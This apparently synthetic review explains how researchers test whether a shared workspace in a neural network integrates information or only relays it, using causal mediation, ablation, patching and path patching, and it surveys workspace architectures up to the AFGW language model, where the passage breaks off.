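# Whether a shared central representation in a neural network integrates information, and how routes around it are detected

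## What integration means, and why a route around the centre is hard to see

A neural network turns an input into an output through many intermediate numbers, called activations. In some networks, several parts write to one set of activations and several parts read from it. That set is a shared central representation, or centre. Some engineers build a centre into a network, and some researchers have reported finding one inside large language models that nobody designed to have it.

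A network with a centre does not necessarily combine its information there. The centre may forward an answer that another part has already computed, or be nearly unused while information travels by other routes. A bypass is any route by which information affects the output without passing through the centre, and a private pathway is a bypass that links one particular sender to one particular receiver.

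### Integration, relay and the global workspace

Suppose a network calculates what a customer owes for lunch. It consists of modules, which are parts with their own inputs, state or memory. One module stores what each customer ordered. Another stores the price of every dish and produces the answer. The order module is the source, because it supplies information, and the price module is the receiver. If the order module writes "soup" to the centre and the price module looks up soup in its own list, the receiver has computed something new by combining the centre's content with other information, which is called integration, or recombination. Now suppose the order module has its own copy of the price list. It can write "four euros" to the centre, and the price module only has to repeat it, so the centre is a relay. Both networks answer correctly, and both fail when an experimenter blocks the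 centre.

Interest in centres of this kind owes much to global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. *Deep Learning and the Global Workspace Theory* (VanRullen and Kanai, 2020) describes it roughly as follows. The brain consists of specialised modules with long-distance connections between them. Attention selects content from a module, because the task calls for it or because the stimulus is strong, and the brain broadcasts that content to other modules. A person is conscious of the content that the modules share at a given moment. The workspace also lets modules solve problems together that none of them could solve alone. Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues later proposed a neuronal version, in which neurons with long-range fibres carry the broadcast. The signature of the broadcast is "ignition", an all-or-none activation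 of a broad network of brain regions. In an artificial network, a workspace is a centre of limited capacity whose content becomes available to many parts at once.

Content can be available without being used. VanRullen and Kanai point out that people do not act on every motor plan or speak every thought aloud. In the artificial workspace they propose, a module takes up a broadcast only if it is connected to the workspace at that moment. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) goes further and treats use as the theory's central claim. It argues that building a channel into a network does not settle what the trained network computes with it.

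Discussions of such systems often run four claims together:

1. Presence: the centre holds the information in question.
2. Dependence: the output changes when the centre's content changes or disappears.
3. Integration: a receiver combines the centre's content with something else.
4. Exclusivity: the information reaches the output through the centre and by no other route.

The lunch network shows how some of the four claims can be true without the others. If the centre holds the customer's order but the price module gets the order over a private pathway and never reads the centre, there is presence without dependence. A relay gives dependence without integration, and also gives exclusivity if it is the only link between the modules. If the price module looks up whatever dish the centre represents but also has a private pathway, there is integration without exclusivity. So evidence for one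 claim has to be weighed as evidence for that claim, and a bypass contradicts exclusivity, but the other three claims may still be true.

### Splitting an effect between the centre and its bypasses

The standard way to measure a bypass comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that asks how much of a cause's influence passes through some intermediate variable. Let x be the original input and x′ a changed one, for instance the same lunch with steak in place of soup. Let W(x) be the content that the centre takes on under input x. And let Y(x, w) be the output, expressed as a number, when the network receives x while the centre holds w, so that an undisturbed run gives Y(x, W(x)). Then:

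- total effect = Y(x′, W(x′)) − Y(x, W(x))
- mediated effect = Y(x, W(x′)) − Y(x, W(x))
- direct effect = Y(x′, W(x)) − Y(x, W(x))

The mediated effect is the change in the output when the centre's content changes to what the new input would produce, while the rest of the network still receives the old input. The direct effect is the change in the output when the network receives the new input but the centre keeps its old content.

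These are the "natural" indirect and direct effects that Pearl (2013) defined for systems of any form in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first presented in 2001. The direct effect was easier to isolate, since one can hold the intermediate variable constant and see what influence remains. The indirect effect was harder because no variable sits on a direct link, so there is nothing to hold constant to block it. Pearl's solution was to leave the cause alone and change only the intermediate variable. In his example, a drug causes headaches, so patients on it take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To find the indirect effect, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken on it. This is rarely possible with people, because it requires observing the same patient both treated and untreated, but an experimenter can easily run the same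 neural network on both inputs, record every activation and mix the two runs at will. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the method to language models, with a single neuron, an attention head or a whole layer as the intermediate variable.

The mediated and direct effects do not generally add up to the total. The remainder is the interaction:

interaction = Y(x′, W(x′)) − Y(x, W(x′)) − Y(x′, W(x)) + Y(x, W(x))

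All three add up to the total effect, because the mixed terms cancel. The interaction is zero in a linear system, but it can be large in neural networks, which are nonlinear.

Suppose the output is Y = 2w + d + wd, where w is the centre's content and d is the signal on a bypass, and the change from x to x′ moves both w and d from 0 to 1. The output rises from 0 to 4, so the total effect is 4. If only w changes, the output rises to 2, which is the mediated effect. If only d changes, it rises to 1, which is the direct effect. The remaining 1 is the interaction, which appears only when both signals are on.

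The measured share of the influence that passes through the centre depends on which run the experimenter starts from. Inserting the new content into the old run gives 2 out of 4, or half. Starting from the new run and putting the old content back into the centre reduces the output from 4 to 1, a loss of 3 out of 4. Both figures are correct, and they differ because only the second includes the interaction. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) shows that, in general, what researchers often report as the indirect effect can be split into a pure indirect part and an interactive part. A claim that a centre carries "75 per cent" of an effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the starting run.

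When the interaction is not zero, some later part of the network responds differently to the centre's content depending on what arrives by the other route. A receiver that integrates information would do the same. What lies outside the mediated effect may therefore partly reflect integration, and should not all be counted as leakage around the centre.

### Two routes that hide each other

Now let the output be Y = max(w, d), the larger of the two signals, with both at 1, so Y is 1. Removing either route alone, by setting w or d to 0, leaves Y at 1 because the other signal is still 1. Removing both routes lowers Y to 0.

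The table compares this rule with the previous one and a third, the product w × d. In each case, both signals go from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the loss when both signals are at 1 and an experimenter sets just one back to 0.

| Rule | Total | Mediated | Direct | Interaction | Loss without the centre | Loss without the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2w + d + wd | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
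| w × d | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| max(w, d) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The product behaves like a drug described in *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates*. The drug activates a protein, then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero even though its total effect is not.

The last two columns show the losses measured by ablation, which means overwriting the activation of part of a network so that it no longer carries its information, then measuring the effect. The loss from ablating the centre equals the mediated effect plus the interaction, and the loss from ablating the bypass equals the direct effect plus the interaction. Under the max rule, the interaction is −1, which cancels the other term in each sum, so both losses are zero. An experimenter who ablated only the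 centre would therefore conclude that it is useless, and one who ablated only the bypass would conclude that no bypass exists.

Philosophers of causation illustrate this problem with an example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example to argue that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes. Mueller distinguishes this case, called overdetermination, from preemption, in which one cause is active and a second would act if the first were absent. Preemption is easier to detect because researchers can remove the part they already know matters and look for other parts that start to matter. Overdetermination gives them no such starting point, because removing any one cause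 has no effect.

Removing routes one after another can produce a misleading result, which is worse than none. Suppose a search tests each route in turn and permanently leaves out any whose removal has no effect. Under the max rule, if it removes the bypass first, the output doesn't change, so the bypass is discarded. Removing the centre then makes the output collapse, and the result wrongly suggests that everything passes through the centre. If the search had started with the centre, it would have credited the bypass with everything. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work through this problem in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* for an OR gate, a unit that is on when either of its inputs is on. The max rule is equivalent to an OR gate when signals are 0 or 1.

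To solve this problem, they recommend testing in both directions, as do Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. "Noising" puts activations from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, to find what is necessary. "Denoising" puts activations from the run with the behaviour into the run without it, to find what is sufficient. For an OR gate, noising one input at a time finds neither input and denoising finds both. For an AND gate, the logical counterpart of w × d, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. The mediated and direct effects defined above both start from the old input, so both routes show up under the max rule and neither does under the product.

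*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), one of the first detailed studies of a working language model, found something close to the max rule in GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI. The study examined how the model completes a sentence that first places Mary and John in a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". A few attention heads, units that move information from one position in the text to another, copied the name Mary to the output. When the researchers disabled all of these "name mover" heads at once, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, most of which had contributed little until then, now did the copying. In Mueller's terms, this is preemption. Compensation is often less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measured case in which the backup restored about 70 per cent of the lost contribution,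 and the remaining 30 per cent is usually enough for an ablation to detect.

It is less clear how common true overdetermination is. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up and each has a measurable effect. A year later Chen and colleagues sorted connections in GPT-2 small into AND, OR and additive types. Removing one OR connection changed the output little, and the connections that met in an OR gate came almost exclusively from heads with the same function. This is weaker evidence of overdetermination than it seems, because they had classed a connection as OR when denoising found it and noising did not, which nearly guaranteed that removing it alone would have a small effect. The test also cannot distinguish two active routes from one active route with a backup.

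### What each intervention can support

Probing is the simplest method and does not intervene on the network. A researcher records the centre's activations on many inputs and trains a small separate model, often a linear classifier, to predict some property from them, such as which dish the customer ordered. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the centre contains the information in a form that a simple model can extract. This supports the claim of presence, but it doesn't support the other three claims, because a probe can succeed on information that no part of the network ever reads. If the probe fails, that is weak evidence of absence, since the information may be there in a form too complicated for the probe.

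Ablation tests whether an output depends on the centre, but how informative the test is depends on the value that replaces the centre's activation. Zero ablation uses zeros, which are an arbitrary choice. Wang and colleagues note that later parts of a network may rely on the average activation as a constant offset, and they found the results of zero ablation noisy. An output may therefore collapse because the network has met a value it never produces by itself, even if the centre carried nothing relevant. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs is a milder change, but the average can also be a value the network never produces. For example, if the activations of two neurons together always trace out a circle, their joint average is the middle of the circle, a point they never reach.

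Resample ablation uses the activation from another real input, and the choice of that input determines what the experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Activations from "The Louvre is in" change only the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation change only the language. If performance drops after a well-chosen resample ablation, that is good evidence that the model depends on the channel, but it cannot distinguish integration from relay, since both need the channel. The lack of a drop proves little, as the max rule shows.

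A transplant, or patch, uses the same operation to answer a different question. The experimenter records an activation on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the output follows the inserted content. Transplanting W(x′) into the run on x yields the mediated effect exactly. A shift in the output shows that it depends on the content of the centre, which the damage from removing the centre would not show. Whether it also shows integration depends on the choice of inputs. If the receiver would give the same new answer by repeating the message as by combining it with its own memory, the transplant cannot distinguish the two, so He and Wu chose inputs for which the answers differ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the inserted value may not fit its new surroundings and that redundant circuits may mask its effect, and recommends control runs that patch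 unrelated states.

Clamping tests exclusivity. The experimenter changes the input from x to x′ but holds the centre at W(x), its value in the original run, which produces the output Y(x′, W(x)). Any remaining change in the output is the direct effect, which must have come through a bypass. If the network rewrites its centre several times before answering, the experimenter has to clamp every rewrite. Otherwise, information will pass through the centre and its effect will look like a bypass.

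A bypass can exist even when the measured direct effect is zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The treatment seems to have no direct effect if aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is none, but the effect shows up if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Similarly, a bypass that only changes how a receiver handles the centre's content will not be detected while the clamp keeps the centre empty or its content irrelevant. Repeating the clamp with several different contents guards against this.

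A clamp reveals that some bypass exists, but not which one. Path patching does that, by changing the signal along one connection while every other connection carries its usual value. Wang and colleagues introduced it for pairs of attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. Their device is to rewrite the network so that each path gets its own copy of the input. Their small example has two processing steps, f₀ and f₁, with connections that skip over each:

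Y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path to the output, so one can number the copies:

Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ is the centre. Changing x₁ and x₃ together gives the mediated effect, and changing x₀ and x₂ together gives the direct effect. Changing x₂ alone isolates the bypass that feeds f₁, and changing x₀ alone isolates the bypass that goes directly to the output.

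Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. In the first, a source affects the output only through the centre. In the second, the source affects the output directly, while the centre reads the same signal and only boosts or dampens the result. Patching whole components gives identical results for both, but patching the direct path from source to output has an effect only in the second.

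Researchers can then test exclusivity as a whole by giving every path that avoids the centre a different input and checking whether the output stays the same. Hypotheses of this form often fail by a wide margin. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested one on induction, the well-studied mechanism by which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". In a two-layer model, they kept the original input on the paths in the textbook account and fed unrelated text to the rest. The account scored 28.2 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent means the model's prediction error stays the same on every example and zero means the account does no better than ignoring the two induction heads. Adding further paths through the first layer raised the score to 48.6 per cent.

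Path patching does not solve the problem posed by the max rule either if the experimenter patches one path at a time. Testing every combination of paths would, but the number of combinations doubles with each additional path, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. The set of heads they had identified in GPT-2 small reproduced 87 per cent of the full model's performance on its own, and it continued to match the model when they disabled the same heads in both, whether at random or one functional group at a time. But a search for disagreements found combinations of heads whose removal from both made the two differ by as much as 87 per cent of the model's original preference for the right name.

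## Networks built with a workspace and judged by performance and lesions

Researchers have built workspaces into deep networks in two main ways. Some train all the modules together and let them exchange information through a small shared memory. Others take modules that already work, each trained on its own kind of data, and add a common space that lets one module's content reach another. In most of these projects, researchers judged the workspace by how well the whole network performed. In a few, they disabled the workspace in a trained network and measured how much performance fell.

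### Slots that all modules write to and read

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, replaced the pairwise links between a network's modules with a workspace, a few slots that each hold a list of numbers. In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, they treated each position in a text or image as a module and removed the links through which every position exchanges information with every other. They made the same change to recurrent networks, which process their input over time.

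At each stage (a layer in a transformer, a time step in a recurrent network), the modules first write and then read. Both steps use attention, which is a weighted average whose weights depend on how well two things match. For writing, each slot produces a "query" from its current content, and each module produces a "key" and a "value" from its state. If M holds the slots, R holds the states of the modules and each W is a learned matrix, then:

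new content = softmax( (M W₁)(R W₂)ᵀ / √d ) · R W₃

The part in brackets scores the match between every slot and every module, where d is the length of a key. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so a larger weight for one module leaves less for the others. If two modules score 2 and 0 for a slot, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the slot takes mostly the first module's value. In a stricter version, only a fixed number of top-scoring modules can write. A gate then blends the new content with the old, so the slots can carry information from one stage to the next.

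For reading, the roles are reversed. Module i produces a query, the slots produce keys and values, and the module adds the result to its own state:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σⱼ sᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here sᵢⱼ is the weight of slot j for module i, and vⱼ is that slot's value. Because the module keeps its own state and processes the sum further, it can combine the broadcast with that state, but it doesn't have to. Training may shrink the values to almost zero, and some workspace models don't use their broadcast.

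In early tests, networks with a workspace scored higher than networks without one. In a toy task, the network had to decide whether three clusters of dots formed an equilateral triangle. The image was a grid of 256 patches, one per module, and the workspace had eight slots. This network learned faster than an ordinary transformer and became more accurate. On CATER, a set of videos in which the network must track an object that others may cover, it was right 71.3 per cent of the time, against 70.8 for the transformer. The workspace used on CATER had eight slots for a sequence of ten positions, so it was hardly a bottleneck. On Atari games, recurrent modules with a workspace had a median score about 1.1 times that of the same modules without one.

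The bouncing-balls task shows the effect of capacity better. The network predicts how several balls will move. A segregation score measures how cleanly it assigns each ball to a separate module, and a score of 1 is perfect.

| Slots in the workspace | Segregation score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace, pairwise links | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
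| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots performed worse than no workspace, and one with ten slots performed only a little better than no workspace. Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for limiting the channel. A network with ten slots could in principle do whatever a network with five does, so the narrow channel probably helped by changing what the modules learned during training. This result doesn't show what the trained network does with its slots.

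Some of these networks had routes around the workspace. In the versions for language and for images of digits, the modules exchanged information through slots in only the four middle layers. The two layers before and the two after were ordinary layers, where all the information could mix. For a set of questions about coloured shapes, the researchers trained a transformer with both a workspace and the usual pairwise attention. It learned more slowly and generalised less well than a transformer with only a workspace, but the researchers did not measure how much information took each route.

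### A common space for modules trained apart

The second design goes back to VanRullen and Kanai's proposal for a global latent workspace. A latent space is a network's compressed internal description of its data, such as the features of an image. The workspace contains a copy of every module's latent space and a shared space that translates between the copies. Attention compares a query from the current task with a key from each module, and connects the modules whose keys match. A very strong or surprising input would have a "master key" that lets it into the workspace whatever the task. The workspace automatically translates any content that enters it into every other module's format.

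Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), in *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*, built a simple version with two modules, one for images and one for descriptions. Each module has an encoder e into the workspace and a decoder d out of it. For an image x with the description y, and with v for vision and t for text, the training aims at four properties:

- translation: d_t(e_v(x)) = y
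- alignment: e_v(x) = e_t(y)
- half cycle: d_v(e_v(x)) = x
- full cycle: d_v(e_t(d_t(e_v(x)))) = x

Each condition has a counterpart in the other direction. The two cycles need no matched pairs, because each compares an input only with itself. With 5,000 matched pairs, the network translated about as well as one trained on 30,000 pairs without the cycles. Across the experiments, the cycles reduced the number of matched pairs needed by a factor of about four to seven.

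Trained on translation alone, the same architecture could translate, but it represented an image and its description in unrelated places in its central space. Each direction of translation had in effect its own separate code. The network's diagram showed a shared space, but the trained network did not have one until training also required alignment.

To test whether the aligned space was common to both modules, they trained a classifier to pick the odd one out of three images, then gave it descriptions instead. Only networks with an aligned workspace performed well after the switch. This is good evidence that the content was present in the workspace in a format that does not depend on its source, but it isn't evidence that the workspace combined anything. Only one module occupied the workspace at a time, so there was nothing in it to combine. The three items entered separately, and the classifier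 compared them outside the workspace. Translating a picture into words is closer to relay, because the content changes format but the receiver adds no information about the case at hand.

Later versions can hold several inputs at once. *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025) describes a workspace whose content is a weighted mixture of an encoded image and an encoded list of attributes. The workspace translates the attributes into an image when the weights are 0 and 1, and blends the two sources when the weights are equal.

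Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, let the network learn the weights. They first trained the workspace with random weights, then froze it and the classifiers that read it. Next, they corrupted all but one of the inputs and trained only a small selector, so any improvement must have come from selection. On a set of simple shapes, the selector had 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two other systems, yet it was more robust at most noise levels not used in training. It also worked on tasks it had not been trained for.

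The best policy in this test is to let one clean input through and block the rest, which is selection rather than the "integration" in the paper's title. A second experiment is closer to a test of integration. The network guessed a film's genre from its uncorrupted poster and synopsis, and it scored 65.3 with learned weights and 60.4 with random ones. Here too, the gain shows that weighting the sources helps. Showing that the network needed both sources would also require a comparison with the better source alone.

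A module can also act on what another has put into the workspace. In *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (2025), gates determine which module exchanges content with the workspace at each step. When the system adds 3 to a handwritten 4, the vision module's gate opens once, an "incrementer" adds 1 to the content three times, and the digit module reads out 7. The workspace does more than relay information here, since the 7 did not exist when the vision module wrote to it. But while the incrementer was being trained, the researchers set the gates, and the number to be added determined how often the incrementer's gate opened. The number therefore acted as a control signal and could affect the answer without appearing in the workspace.

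### What a gain in performance can show

In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa and colleagues (2024) tested a workspace on a more realistic task. Their agent has to find the source of a sound, such as a dripping sink, in simulated buildings scanned from real ones. The sound stops after a while, so the agent may have to rely on memory and sight. It has one module for vision and one for hearing. A central working memory serves as the workspace, and an attention mechanism updates it by selecting from both modules and from the memory's previous content. The updated memory determines the next action, and both sensory modules receive it at the following step. The baseline agent has the same sensory modules and a central memory, but lacks the attention mechanism and the broadcast to the sensory modules. Both agents learned by imitating an expert, from 500,000 recorded steps.

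Dossa and colleagues varied the size of the working memory and trained each agent five times at each size. The workspace agent succeeded in about 80 per cent of episodes at every size except 256, where some runs went badly. The baseline was less stable at small sizes and became competitive only as the memory grew, so the workspace agent had no advantage at large sizes. The researchers concluded that the task needs little memory and is a poor test of capacity, since the workspace agent did about as well with a small memory as with a large one.

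The advantage at small sizes is hard to interpret. In both agents, everything must pass through a central memory to affect the action, so the experiment compared two ways of using that memory. These differed in both attention and broadcast, and either could have produced the gain.

Agents with small memories mixed sight and sound more and shifted their attention during an episode, while the largest settled early into a nearly fixed pattern. Different runs developed different patterns but performed similarly. The connections that carry the broadcast into the sensory modules had larger weights than those that carry sensory input, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents use the broadcast. This evidence is indirect, because they did not clamp the broadcast to test whether its content changed the agent's actions. They also trained probes to read the category of the sounding object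 from the working memory. In both agents, accuracy fell abruptly when the sound stopped, so the workspace did not obviously retain the category, which seemed the most useful fact to remember. The agents may often have been close enough by then to finish by sight.

A performance gain is a difference between two networks that were trained separately, and the better one may be ahead because it is easier to train, has a longer memory or usefully restricts what its modules can exchange. Goyal and colleagues found that resetting the workspace slots at every layer made learning much slower, which suggests that part of the benefit came from memory across layers. None of these advantages requires a module that receives the broadcast to combine it with other information.

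A network's success is sometimes stronger evidence of integration than its lead over a rival. If no single module receives enough information to answer, and the modules are linked only through the workspace, a network that still answers correctly must have combined information from different modules somewhere. The triangle task comes close to meeting these conditions, because each patch is only four pixels wide and the three clusters lie in different parts of the image. But the information could have been combined in several places. The slots might have mixed it during writing, or a module in the middle of the image might have computed the answer and written it back for the output position to repeat. The output position might also have combined the information itself. Success therefore shows that the network as a whole integrates information, but not which part does so.

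### Lesions without retraining

Disabling the workspace in a trained network avoids the problem of comparing two networks that learned different things. Phua (2025) did this in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, using small agents in a grid world that all learned by imitating an expert. One agent reacts only to what it currently sees, and a second adds a recurrent memory. A third, the workspace agent, has four slots of 16 numbers each. New content goes into the first empty slot, or overwrites the first slot if all are full, so modules do not compete to write. The part that chooses actions reads all the slots together. A fourth agent adds a "self-model", which summarises the agent's internal state and produces a confidence rating.

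In the main workspace experiment, two cues, a colour and a type of object, appear briefly in each episode. The agent receives the cues only through the workspace and must later report them one after the other. An episode succeeds only if both reports are right. After training, Phua cut the workspace to two slots or to none, without retraining the agent. Except for the last row, the table gives averages over 20 independently trained agents.

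| Measure | Four slots | Two slots | No slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports correct | 99.5% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Ignition sharpness | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Global Broadcast Index | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0, by definition |
| Cue decodable during the delay (5 agents) | about 0.51 | about 0.51 | about −0.12 |

The collapse without any slots confirms that the cues could enter only through them, so no trained agent of this design could have kept its score. The two agents without a workspace did badly for the same reason, so their results don't show whether a workspace is better than an ordinary memory. Phua also checked for leakage by other routes and found none. The lesioned agents' score of zero is below chance. Independent guessing would succeed in about 2 per cent of episodes, or about 13 of the 640 that Phua ran, so these agents were making systematic errors.

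The result with two slots is more interesting because it was not guaranteed, but it has at least two explanations. Two slots may be too few to protect two cues from later content, or the reader, which had learned to interpret four slots, may have failed because half of its usual input was missing. Training agents with two slots from the start would help to tell these explanations apart. The drop itself is clear, although Phua gives its standardised size as 9.70 in one place and 1.65 in another. The averages and their spread fit the larger figure. A separate score for decisions at the time of reporting is 89.2 per cent with four slots. This is lower than the score for getting both reports right, so the two scores cannot be based on the same decisions.

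The last row of the table shows how much better than chance a simple decoder can recover a cue from the agent's internal state while the agent is not allowed to report it. The score was as high with two slots as with four, although success at the task fell by more than two thirds. The comparison is inexact because the decoder recovered only a single two-way label, while the task required both cues. Still, it suggests that the decoder could read information that the agent failed to use.

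The ignition and broadcast measures are less informative than their names suggest. Ignition sharpness is the steepest rise in the workspace's overall activation, so it must be zero when the workspace is fixed at zero. The uncertainty ranges for four and two slots also overlap (0.06 to 0.26 and 0.02 to 0.10).

The Global Broadcast Index compares the slots with one another and uses no measurements of the parts of the agent that read them. For each slot, it divides the similarity to each other slot by the slot's total similarity to the others, squares these shares and subtracts their sum from 1. If four slots are all equally similar, each has three shares of one third, and the index is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67. If there are only two slots, each has a single share of 1, and the index is 0 whatever they contain. The reported values, 0.66 and 0.03, are almost identical to these. The fall therefore follows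 from the number of slots and is not evidence that fewer parts of the agent received the information.

Phua tried a third measure, adapted from integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how far a system forms a unified whole. Phua disturbed each agent with a pulse of noise and measured how hard the resulting activity was to compress. If complex activity indicated integration, the workspace agent should have scored highest. It scored 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the recurrent agent and 0.84 for the one without memory. Phua reported this as a negative result and suggested that a bottleneck makes activity more regular, while a failing network can look complex because it is disorganised.

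Another lesion replaced the self-model's output with zeros. Accuracy barely changed, falling from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent, but the confidence ratings no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a right answer received a higher rating than a wrong one fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance. Again the wiring made this inevitable, because the confidence rating depends only on the self-model. Phua then disabled the workspace and left the self-model intact, and that probability was 0.49.

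This second lesion is closer to a test of integration, because the self-model also receives the recurrent memory and the agent's upcoming action. Those inputs alone were not enough. The self-model may have combined them with the workspace's content or used only the workspace. Alternatively, the lesion may have turned the agent's decisions into guesses, which would leave confidence with little to track.

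### Noise in the broadcast

Phua also added random noise to the slots after writing and before reading. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.04, compared with 1 for normal activations, cut the workspace agent's reporting accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent, and noise at 0.10 brought it close to chance. Standard remedies, including training with noise in the slots, did not help. The self-model agent stayed above 80 per cent even at 0.50. Phua attributes the workspace agent's fragility to broadcasting, which amplifies noise along with information unless something else filters the noise out.

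One of the controls makes this explanation doubtful. The self-model agent has the same kind of workspace, and it remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let the actions depend directly on the slots. Broadcasting alone therefore does not make an agent fragile. The difference more likely lies in how the reader learned to interpret the slots. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which Phua measured very steep gradients from the slots to the output, so small changes in a slot could produce large changes in behaviour. Phua accepts that the robustness does not come from the self-model's filtering alone and attributes it more broadly to the agent's design and training. The robustness was also less uniform than the main result suggests. In a pilot with five self-model agents, two fell to 75 per cent accuracy at a noise level of about 0.17.

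### Why a collapse fits both relay and integration

Noise and lesions can both show that a network depends on its workspace, and the workspace agent clearly depends on its slots. But its task was to store two cues and report them on request, which requires little more than relaying them. Removing the slots doesn't show whether they integrate information or only relay it, because a receiver that combined the cues with its own knowledge would have failed in the same way, just as both versions of the lunch network fail without their centre.

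Partially lesioning the workspace also does not show whether it relays information or integrates it. Relayed and integrated messages can both degrade gradually, and a sudden failure may only mean that the receiver needs a minimum amount of signal.

Changing only the information stored in the receiving module would distinguish a network that integrates information from one that only relays it. If the price of soup were changed only in the price module's list, an integrating network would give the new price, while a relay would still give the old one.

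## A language model whose modules can communicate only through a workspace

An experimenter who wants to change a fact only in the receiver's memory needs a network whose modules have separate memories and no unknown routes between them. The language model AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), built by He and Wu, meets both requirements. It has 6.9 million parameters, and its modules can exchange information only through a workspace. He and Wu tested in turn whether the model depends on the workspace, whether the receiver combines the broadcast with its own memory, how the broadcast acts inside the receiver, and whether one message can serve several receivers.

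### Split memories and one broadcast

Each input describes a small world of four people, four objects and four places. Some records link objects to people ("The holder of football is Jeff.") and others link people to places ("Jeff is in the room."). The model can answer a local question, such as "Where is Jeff?", from one record. A composition question, such as "Where is the football?", takes two, because the model must find who holds the football and then where that person is. In other composition questions, the model is given a place and must name the object there.

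AFGW has four modules. The holder module can read only the records of who holds what, and the location module can read only the records of where people are. The other two have no memory and only compete for the workspace. The model encodes every record separately, so a record about holders cannot pick up information about locations. The type of question determines which module answers. The location module answers "Where is the football?", so for this question it is the receiver and the holder module is the source.

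The model goes through four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, for each word of its answer. In each round, a module with a memory takes four steps:

1. It forms queries from its private state, the question, the answer so far and the current broadcast.
2. It uses the queries to retrieve records from its own memory.
3. It updates its private state with what it retrieved and with the broadcast.
4. It writes a packet for the workspace.

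The packets then compete with one another and with an empty option. If p is a module's packet and π its weight, the next broadcast is the weighted sum

b(r + 1) = Σ π(r) p(r)

where r is the round, the sum runs over the modules, and all the weights, including that of the empty option, add up to 1. Every module receives the same broadcast in the following round. A packet has 640 numbers, of which 128 summarise what the module retrieved. The other 512 are mixtures of the representations of the words in the retrieved records, so a packet can carry a name such as "Jeff" almost literally.

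Retrieval favours the last record that matches. Each record a gets a match score m between 0 and 1, and its weight is

w(a) = m(a) × Π (1 − m(j)), taken over all records j that come after a

If an earlier record scores 0.9 and a later one 0.8, the later record gets a weight of 0.8, the earlier one gets 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the remaining 0.02 goes to an empty result. The order of the records can therefore affect an answer. To check that their findings did not depend on order, He and Wu also trained two models whose retrieval ignores it, and the findings were the same.

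The output head, which produces words, can read the question, the answer so far, the receiver's final private state and the words the receiver retrieved last. It cannot read the workspace, so a broadcast can affect the answer only by changing what the receiver does. Without this restriction and the split memories, a model may not need its broadcast. In a related model where one module could read every record and the output head could read the workspace, the modules barely used the broadcast.

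The researchers decided which records each module can read and which module answers, but they did not program the messages. In the first stage of training, both memory modules could read all the records, and the model was trained only on local questions. In the second stage, the researchers split the memories, introduced the shared broadcast and added composition questions. Training rewarded only the right words in the final answer, with no separate reward for the holder module sending a name or the location module looking one up.

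The main results come from four models, two trained on each of two datasets. Together, the models correctly answered 2,006 of 2,048 composition questions about new worlds (98 per cent). Each model received 512 questions, and models with the same training data received the same ones, so the total covers 1,024 distinct questions.

### What the receiver can answer alone

He and Wu switched the workspace off by setting every broadcast to zero for every module, in every round and for every word of the answer. The four models then answered only 488 of the 2,048 composition questions correctly, a loss of 69 to 78 percentage points per model. Correct answers to local questions fell only from 2,027 to 2,011. The modules could evidently still read their memories and produce words, so the loss was specific to questions that need information from both memories.

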